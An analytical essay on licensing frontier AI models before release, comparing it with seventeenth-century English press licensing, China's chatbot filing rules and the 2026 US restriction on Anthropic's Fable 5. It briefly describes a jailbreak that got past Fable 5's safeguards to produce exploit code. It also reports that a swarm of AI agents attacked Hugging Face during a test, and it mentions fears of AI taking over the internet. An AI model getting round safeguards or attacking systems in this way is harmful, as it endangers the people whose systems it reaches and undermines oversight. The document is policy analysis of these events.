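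An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Being too strict isn't a ground for revocation. Seventeenth-century licensers had a similar incentive to be strict, because a minister might blame them for a seditious book but would hardly notice a good one that never appeared.

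### China's filing system

China already requires approval for public AI services and reviews their content. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots. A company tests its own model and applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there try the service themselves before forwarding the application to the national office. Although the procedure is called a filing, it works as a release licence because a company can't lawfully launch a public chatbot without completing it.

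A technical standard from 2024 sets the passing scores. It lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", then discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of personal rights. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set it ought to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. Without that limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

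China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. These numbers count against the claim that advance approval must halt an AI industry. The system also shows that a government can test a model for its politics, roughly as a licenser read a pamphlet for sedition, and score the result. This is evidence that the same system could test for both political content and biological weapons risks, but not that a programme built for the latter would drift into political censorship, since China built its system partly to control political content.

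The filing requirement applies to services offered to the public in China. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt, so the requirement is a weak control on weights that Chinese companies publish for users abroad.

### Standards, deadlines and appeals

The modern American proposals define harm much more narrowly than the Act of 1662 did. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the test for adequate protection is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose one assessor thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will help someone kill a million people. The expected toll is

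1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths.

Another assessor puts the chance at one in a million, so the expected toll is one death. No existing test could settle which of them is right. The definition stops officials from refusing a model because it is "offensive", but they would still have a lot of discretion within its limits.

The proposals differ most over what happens when the official is late. Under the Licensing Act, a licenser who did nothing had in effect refused the book, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline.

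American drug law once worked in a similar way. As *Certified Safe* recounts, a liquid medicine that contained a poison killed more than a hundred people in 1937, and Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. But it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Another reviewer might have let the drug through. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, and in 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that drugs worked.

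Khan suggests that an agency that misses its review deadline should get a limited extension, instead of the model being approved automatically. That seems better than either automatic approval or open-ended review, provided the law also limits the number of extensions. Otherwise the agency could hold a model back indefinitely, as a bishop could with a manuscript.

The new proposals are clearly better than the old Act at giving reasons and allowing appeals. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would publish their reviews, and a developer could challenge a penalty through a fast court procedure. The Senate bill would give each developer a formal report on the risks that testers found. American courts require any official who licenses speech to provide some safeguards of this kind. But a tester who finds that a model can help make a pathogen can't publish the details, so the public would have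 to rely on a summary in the cases that matter most.

Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient reviewer. An author who took his book from the Archbishop's chaplain to the Bishop's did the same. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least when the stakes are high. Having only one official licenser would prevent shopping, but a developer could not turn to another reviewer if that one were prejudiced.

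### Changes after approval

Milton wrote in *Areopagitica* that an author who had a new idea while his book was in the press had to take it back to the same licenser, because the printer didn't dare depart from the licensed copy. The author had to do this for every addition and hope the licenser had time to review it. Meanwhile, the printer either waited or published a worse book without the addition.

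AI developers would have to return for review much more often than book publishers did, because they constantly update their models and the software around them. Every proposal that requires a review therefore needs a rule about which changes are big enough to require another. In its blueprint, OpenAI calls for clear thresholds but leaves them to be set later. Anthropic would require a new public report when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in a dangerous area, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, publishing a model's weights could count as a substantial modification even if the developer had not changed them. That is sensible, since publication removes the developer's control over the model.

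Secret changes to a model's weights are easier to detect than secret changes to a book. A licenser had to compare two texts page by page, whereas a computer can reduce a file of weights to a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters a single number. But the weights are only part of what an official would approve. The developer can give the same model new instructions, connect it to new tools or remove a filter without changing that code.

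A model can also prove more capable than anyone knew at approval, because users find better ways to work with it. Anderljung and colleagues would have developers repeat their risk assessments when that happens. A licenser could misjudge a book's effect on its readers, but the words he had approved stayed the same.

### Milton's complaint about licensers

Milton thought licensing would fail partly because of who the licensers would be. He argued that anyone who decides which books may appear should be unusually learned and judicious, but that such a person would find nothing more tedious than endlessly reading books he hadn't chosen. Able people would avoid the job, and England would get licensers who were "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary".

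Milton's prediction that able people would find licensing too tedious proved only partly right over the next few decades. Gilbert Mabbott, who licensed weekly newspapers for Parliament, gave up the post in May 1649, but apparently because he had come to object to licensing rather than because it bored him. Milton himself was licensing a government newspaper by 1651. L'Estrange wanted the work, won his post with a pamphlet on how to control the press and, as Deazley notes, kept it until 1688. Able people would do the job if they believed in it, and an energetic licenser was probably worse for authors than a lazy one.

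The objection that reviewing is boring is even weaker for AI. Government testers examine the most advanced models before almost anyone else, and Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so testers would not have to work through a pile of submissions they did not choose, as press licensers did. Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted very capable people. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and was one of Anderljung's co-authors, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind.

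Money is the more serious problem. Khan estimates that a House draft bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Testing a model is fairly cheap compared with training one, but the agency would also have to pay for secure computing facilities and compete with AI companies for staff. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI hire faster, but Khan points out that this wouldn't reduce the difference in pay. Few people outside the companies have the necessary experience, so many testers would come from the companies, and some would expect to go back. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they regulated. That would reduce the temptation to please a future employer but also make a government job less attractive to the people the agency most needs.

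Even excellent staff would lack some of the tools they need. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, although CAISI would evaluate both under OpenAI's blueprint. When regulators know less than the company, they tend to let it check its own work. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and FAA staff didn't fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes.

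Staffing matters most under OpenAI's plan, because developers get automatic permission to release a model if its review is late, and an overworked CAISI would miss its deadlines. If Congress keeps that rule, Khan wants it to fund CAISI in proportion to the number of evaluations the agency must carry out.

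## The American restrictions on AI models in 2026

At the start of 2026, no American statute required a licence to release an AI model. The restrictions that followed came only from the executive branch, and officials imposed most of them by letter or request.

### From Mythos to the June order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to admit more companies, the White House refused. Anthropic complied, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the White House had any legal say in the matter. The European Union had been pressing for access for its own important firms, so Mowshowitz wondered whether the refusal was about security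 or about punishing the Europeans.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, an earlier version set the review period at 90 days. The law firm adds that the public may wait longer than 30 days, since a general release usually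 comes after the partners have had access.

Trump's order also denies that its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security pointed out that he couldn't lawfully have created one this way, because he had invoked no statute that allowed it. The denial applies only to that section and doesn't limit any powers officials have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

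### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign and reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

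Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Most export controls are public rules, but in an "is informed" letter BIS confidentially tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

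Commerce's letter required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 rather than formally banning the model, and Anthropic had no such licence. This makes the letter a closer match for press licensing than most of the bills before Congress, though it applied to a single company and came after the release.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers see which legal provisions Commerce had relied on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the choice of provisions odd. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet it applied the restriction to all foreign citizens except lawful US residents, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging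 technology essential to national security.

### Whether using a model is an export

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, American export law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Somebody who receives a model's weights has probably received the technology. A user of Fable 5 sends questions over the internet and gets answers back, but never sees the weights.

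The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this is probably not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

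Commerce could answer that a model's users can copy much of its ability through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot a controlled release, because the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code one. That is a good legal argument, but distillation is also a practical worry. Mowshowitz reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Even so, distillation is a reason to stop people who send suspicious numbers of questions, which most foreign users of Fable 5 did not do.

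Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible on its face and suggests another legal basis for it. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer might count as technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. This would justify controls on some answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers. The letter also named the two models rather than a type of answer.

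Congress doesn't seem to have thought existing law covered remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The Biden administration had put model weights on the export control list, but BIS under Trump rescinded that rule in May 2025. A control on weights might not have helped much anyway, because it would have reached Anthropic's foreign staff, including people the company might have needed to fix the safeguards, but not the ordinary users whose access worried the government.

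### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, who had been the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that could help make a cyberweapon work. The partner turned out to be Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that a senior White House official told Politico the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic before it turned to export controls.

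Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic thought that if the government withdrew models for weaknesses of this kind, no developer could release a model.

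Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the restrictions ended, gives more detail and is slightly less reassuring. Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit one of the flaws. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, all eight succeeded, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, the restriction kept very little from China that it didn't already have. The results don't show how much more an attacker could have got out of Fable 5 with the same trick, although Anthropic insists that the trick was narrow. The government has published no evidence, so outsiders can examine only Anthropic's.

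Many critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it tried to limit how the military could use its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June letter as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Two weeks later, however, it also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, even though OpenAI had signed the sort of Pentagon contract that Anthropic wouldn't. That makes pure spite less likely. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the motive matters less than the government's lack of a trusted procedure for checking one company's word against another's, which was a problem even if its technical case was sound.

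### How the restrictions ended

The Commerce Department eased the restriction in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own employees and to more than a hundred American institutions named in an appendix to his letter. He was licensing users more than the model itself, rather like the permission Catholics once needed to read the Bible in a vernacular language.

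On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. According to Lutnick's letter, as reported by 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one.

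OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said that OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. The government cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had complied with the government's request without, as far as is publicly known, receiving an "is informed" letter.

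### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators and is a customer of Anthropic, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so part of its team would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a company can't win back the ground it loses while its competitors keep working.

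In its complaint, Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion disputed that using a model through the cloud is a "release". It also argued that Fable 5 counts as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from emergency economic sanctions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

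Legion dropped its suit once Anthropic had restored access, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not settle whether the letter was legal. This may well happen again, because a three-week restriction can do a lot of damage to a business but is likely to end before a court rules on it.

### The secret framework

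The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House didn't release it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same on 13 October. The public couldn't find out, for example, which models the framework covers or whether companies that join it may still share their models with foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned Congress in July that Trump's order didn't define a covered frontier model and provided no new money for the work.

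Companies have begun to fill part of the gap themselves. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it let attackers do more beyond what existing tools allow, worked for more kinds of attack, needed less effort or was easier to obtain. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, and offered to work on a voluntary testing standard for the industry. A common scale would help officials compare jailbreaks, but somebody would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

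### Licensing without published standards

Dean Ball, who would rather regulate AI companies than their models, had predicted that the voluntary programme would become compulsory in practice. On 26 June he wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that it had, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company must do to get a licence. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Ball also thinks that the White House will refuse by default until it has rules, and that the officials who understand AI had little influence. CAISI, the government's own testing centre, was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute, although Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5.

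The libertarian Cato Institute opposes an agency that approves AI models in the way the FDA approves medicines. But Londoño (2026), writing for Cato in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the informal system may be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, and companies can contest its decisions, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over another company's claim. Londoño probably makes the FDA sound better than it is, since he also accuses it of ordering extra reviews for political reasons. He also concludes that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Fable 5 is a poor example of this, because Anthropic says it spent weeks testing the safeguards with the government before the launch. If so, cooperation didn't protect Anthropic, which makes the lack of a published standard look even worse.

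The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, objects most to the unequal treatment of companies, since one faced export controls while others with similar models got a voluntary scheme (Noble and McSherry, 2026, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*). The EFF accepts that the dangers of AI hacking may eventually justify limited rules, but it considers export controls especially open to abuse and restrictions on models a threat to free expression.

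Of these writers, Mowshowitz is the most sympathetic to licensing itself. He thinks requiring permission for the leading companies' largest models is or will soon be necessary, provided the procedures are formal and hard to abuse. He blames the improvised version partly on people who spent years insisting that no such rules would ever be needed. Rozenshtein leaves open whether there should be a licensing system, but says that if the federal government intends to switch models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic also wants a statute, and said so again in its statement on the day of the shutdown.

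In the government's defence, it had to deal with a new danger before any legislature had written rules for it, and it released both companies' models within weeks. A formal review like those for aircraft or drugs would have taken far longer. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the framework was still secret in October. Officials may need to classify the details of a hacking test, as the Atlantic Council article accepts, but they could still publish how serious a flaw must be before they act and how a company can appeal.

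### England without the Licensing Act, 1679 to 1685

Charles II also lacked a licensing statute for a time. The Licensing Act lapsed in 1679, when his opponents in Parliament were trying to keep his Catholic brother James from inheriting the throne. Unlicensed newspapers appeared in London that summer, and several supported the opposition.

Charles turned to his judges, who advised in 1680, under Lord Chief Justice William Scroggs, that the king could lawfully forbid anyone to print news without his permission, because unlicensed news tended to disturb the peace. Charles based his proclamation that May on this opinion. The judges weren't deciding a case when they gave it, and the king could dismiss any of them at will.

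Scroggs's court soon went further and banned anyone from printing or publishing the *Weekly Pacquet of Advice from Rome*, an anti-Catholic periodical by Henry Care, without waiting for a jury to convict Care. The House of Commons condemned the order that December as an illegal attempt to make law, and then impeached Scroggs. Charles dissolved Parliament before the Lords could try Scroggs. The newspapers came back for a while when the opposition was strong, but the Crown shut most of them down once the opposition was weak. After James became king, his Parliament revived the Act in 1685.

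The English courts eventually rejected the legal theory behind the proclamation. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), a case about a search of a writer's papers, Lord Camden denied that judges could make law by announcing their opinion outside a case. His ruling came 85 years after the proclamation, when the newspapers it had closed were long gone.

Charles's press controls were fairly similar to the 2026 restrictions. In both cases, the executive wanted a power that no current statute clearly gave it, and stretched a broad legal idea to cover it. Scroggs's court banned one periodical by name, much as Commerce restricted two models by name. Neither government treated everyone alike. Charles was more open, though, because he had to publish his proclamation for printers to obey it, while Commerce put its demands in a confidential letter. The Americans have an important advantage in that the president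 can't dismiss their judges, but this helps only if a case lasts long enough for the judges to decide it.

Charles's proclamation also covered less than the Licensing Act had. It applied only to news, so a printer could publish a sermon or a medical book without permission. The American measures have applied to even fewer products, but Fable 5 was a general tool, so people who used it for work unrelated to computer security also lost access.

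### What a statute adds

The Atlantic Council article proposes a statute that would commit the government in advance to published criteria for restricting a model and allow BIS to act only on CAISI's written findings. In an emergency, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after thirty days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Under these rules, the government could still have suspended Fable 5, but Anthropic could have appealed against a stated reason, and members of Congress would have seen the evidence that weekend.

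The expiry date may be the most useful part. The Licensing Act had one, so the Commons could end press licensing in 1695 by refusing to renew the Act. They could not end the proclamation of 1680 this way. They could only denounce the court that supported the king, and Charles II dismissed them.

But the Licensing Act also shows that a statute alone guarantees little. Parliament passed it openly, but it let licensers decide what was "offensive", with no deadline and no appeal. Commerce's 2026 letter also cited a statute, which Congress had passed in 2018 in terms broad enough for officials to try applying it to a chatbot. A new AI law with equally loose wording would make the next restriction easier to defend in court without making it any fairer.

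Congress also cannot easily protect the regulator from the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in the same week that Commerce lifted the controls, the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission at will. Mowshowitz quotes Ben Rossen's warning that the president could also dismiss the leaders of any commission with power to license training runs or restrict releases. The officials who decided on models would then depend on the president, as Scroggs depended on Charles, though an American company could still challenge their decision before an independent judge.

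The government would also keep its informal power over companies that want its business. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the government can get much of what a licensing law would give it by making cooperation a condition of federal work. Companies can refuse, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms. Congress could limit what officials may demand in return for contracts, but such a limit would be hard to enforce when a company accepts a request without complaint, as OpenAI very nearly did with GPT-5.6.

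## The Stationers' Company and the fear that AI firms will capture their regulator

Some companies ask the government to regulate their whole industry. The Stationers' Company did this repeatedly in its first century and gained a lot in return. Opponents of AI licensing suspect that the leading AI companies hope for something similar. They call it regulatory capture, the distortion of regulation to serve the firms it should restrain.

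### The bargain between Crown and Company

The stationers had wanted a royal charter since at least 1542. According to *World book heritage 39a press control* (2020), they failed to get one that year because their draft claimed too much power. Mary I's charter of 1557 gave them a near-monopoly of English printing, and the Company's register protected each member's titles.

In return, the Company policed the book trade. Its Master and Wardens could search the premises of any printer, binder or bookseller in the kingdom and seize illegal books, which they could burn or keep for the Company's own use. Anyone who resisted faced three months in prison and a fine of 100 shillings, half of which went to the Company.

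This arrangement suited both the Crown and the Company. The Crown had no police force to search printing shops, while the Company's Wardens knew who owned a press and could often recognise a printer's type. The Company got the legal power to raid its competitors.

The Stationers' Company's senior members gained the most. In 1603 James I granted the Company exclusive rights to psalms, almanacs and other books that sold steadily. The Company ran these as a joint business and reserved the largest shares for its senior members, while a journeyman who printed the almanacs might never earn more than his wages.

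### The Company asks for more

On 4 May 1586 the leading stationers petitioned the Privy Council, and the Star Chamber issued its decree seven weeks later. Deazley sees the petition as the point where the stationers began using Elizabeth's worries about religious books to serve their own business. Harvey, a New Zealand judge, writes that the Star Chamber issued both the 1586 and 1637 decrees at the Company's request. He probably gives the Company too much credit for the first, since Archbishop Whitgift also wanted it.

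After the Star Chamber was abolished in 1641, the Company turned to Parliament. The First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts that Parliament, with the Company's encouragement, ordered the Stationers in July 1641 and January 1642 to record the name of anyone who brought them something to print. These orders did little to protect the Company's property, and in April 1643 the Company published a much more ambitious petition, *To the High Court of Parliament*. A note on an early copy attributes it to Henry Parker, a well-known defender of Parliament's cause, so the Company had apparently hired a good advocate.

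The petition's main argument was that the state could control the press only if printers made a decent living. With too many printers, the Company argued, some would grow poor, and poor printers would print illegal books, just as hungry cattle break out of an overstocked field. The Company therefore asked Parliament to limit the number of apprentices and printing houses, restore the stationers' exclusive rights, and appoint "severe Examiners" to license books. On enforcement, it claimed that "no man can so effectually prosecute, as Stationers themselves".

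The Company anticipated the charge of monopoly. It argued that property in books differed from a monopoly of some other goods, because people need food and clothes but few need any particular book. It also argued that exclusive rights made books cheaper and more plentiful, helped authors to support their studies and provided for the widows and orphans of stationers.

Parliament agreed to most of this in its ordinance of June 1643. The text on British History Online begins with praise for "the diligence of the company of Stationers". The ordinance renewed the Company's powers of search and seizure, but also extended them to Parliament's own officers.

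### Printers and authors object

Printers disliked the Company's government at least as much as outsiders did. By the 1640s booksellers controlled the Company, and printers mostly worked for them. The printers complained to Parliament in *The Petition of the Masters and Workmen Printers of London* that the booksellers ruled an art "they are altogether ignorant of". The Folger Library lists the petition under 1642 as *To the right honorable, the knights, citizens, and burgesses*.

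The petitioners also attacked four royal patents. One covered English Bibles, another all law books, a third Bibles and grammars in Latin, Greek and Hebrew, and the fourth anything printed on one side of a sheet. They said that none of the patent holders had ever trained as a printer and that books would cost a quarter less without these patents.

But the printers did not want a free trade either. They asked Parliament for the power to regulate printing themselves, and they too promised to stop seditious books, which they blamed on the booksellers' ignorance.

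Authors had a different grievance. In the 1620s, the poet George Wither complained that a stationer could enter a manuscript in the register and own it permanently, even if he had obtained it without the author's permission. Wither was not a neutral witness, because James I had granted him a patent requiring booksellers to bind his hymns with every copy of the English psalms, and the Company was resisting it. Milton and later John Locke also attacked the Company's monopoly.

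The Company's members also disagreed over exclusive printing rights. In 1643 eleven of them tried to get the sole right to print a new edition of the Bible. The rest petitioned against them in the Stationers' Company's *To the Honourable House of Commons in this present Parliament assembled*, asking that the whole Company share the benefit.

### Did the searchers look for sedition or piracy?

The Company's officers searched both for pirated books and for books the Crown wanted suppressed. In the early 1580s John Wolfe, a printer who belonged to the Fishmongers' guild, openly printed books to which other men held royal patents. After a long fight over these property rights, the Company won him over with membership, and by 1587 it had made him its beadle, the officer who carried out its searches. In April 1588 he raided the shop of Robert Waldegrave, a Puritan printer, and seized his press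 and a pamphlet against the bishops. The Company had no printing rights to protect in that case, so it was plainly doing the Crown's work.

The Company enforced licensing less reliably when its members made money from illegal books. Parliament's ordinance of 1643 praised the Company but listed "Stationers and Printers" first among the people who had set up secret presses. Roger L'Estrange, in the pamphlet that won him his post, urged Charles II's government not to leave enforcement to the Company, because its members profited from the books they were supposed to seize.

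A count of raids wouldn't fully separate the Company's efforts to suppress sedition from its efforts to stop piracy. Wardens could search a shop for both on the same visit, and an unlicensed book was often also a pirated one. But the Company's petitions show that it always wanted to protect its copies, and that it offered to hunt for sedition when it wanted something from the government.

### How a model licence could protect the companies it covers

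Critics of AI licensing think the same thing could happen in three stages. It starts with the cost of compliance, much of which is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose that testing, security and legal work for a licence cost any applicant $50 million a year. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so it would spend

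$50 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.08%

of its revenue on the licence. A rival with $100 million in revenue would spend half.

Officials have to write the rules, but the people who understand the technology best work for the AI companies, so the rules will tend to resemble what those companies already do. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) makes this charge against Anthropic, which wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted. Anthropic would spend almost nothing extra to comply with such a rule.

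Finally, licensing keeps newcomers out. An established company can keep selling its old model while it waits for approval for the next one, but a new company has nothing to sell until officials approve its first. Investors in a new company must therefore accept the risk of delay or refusal as well as the usual risk that the product will fail.

The suspicion took hold in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to the Senate and asked for an agency to license powerful AI projects. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, warned at the same hearing that such rules might only keep out smaller players. Altman answered that the rules should apply to OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and should not slow down start-ups or open-source developers. Dario Amodei took a similar position that summer, and *Certified Safe* lists both men among the public supporters of approval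 before release.

Altman later changed his mind. In 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval would be disastrous for American leadership in AI, and OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 gave the government no power to stop a release. This was a surprisingly quick reversal if he had wanted a licence to keep out competitors. But it fits with OpenAI following its own interests, because by 2025 a licence would have slowed its frequent releases, and the new administration did not want to create one.

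That administration took the capture argument seriously from the start. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might just want to crush future competitors. David Sacks accused the industry's safety advocates of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

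### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The argument became much fiercer in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that the leading companies slow down together. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

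In the first part of his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require other companies to do the same. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones such as China's.

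The second part has a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly closely resembles one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption.

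Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that a joint slowdown would leave them with less value for their money. They object to rivals making such an agreement before asking Congress for an exemption, but not to companies asking for one or to a company slowing down on its own.

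Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and uses his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint doesn't allege that the safety worries are fake. Its weak point may be that the executives could publicly agree that everyone should slow down without agreeing to do it.

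An antitrust waiver would need political support in Washington, and Amodei has little. Senator Josh Hawley, who supports compulsory testing, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

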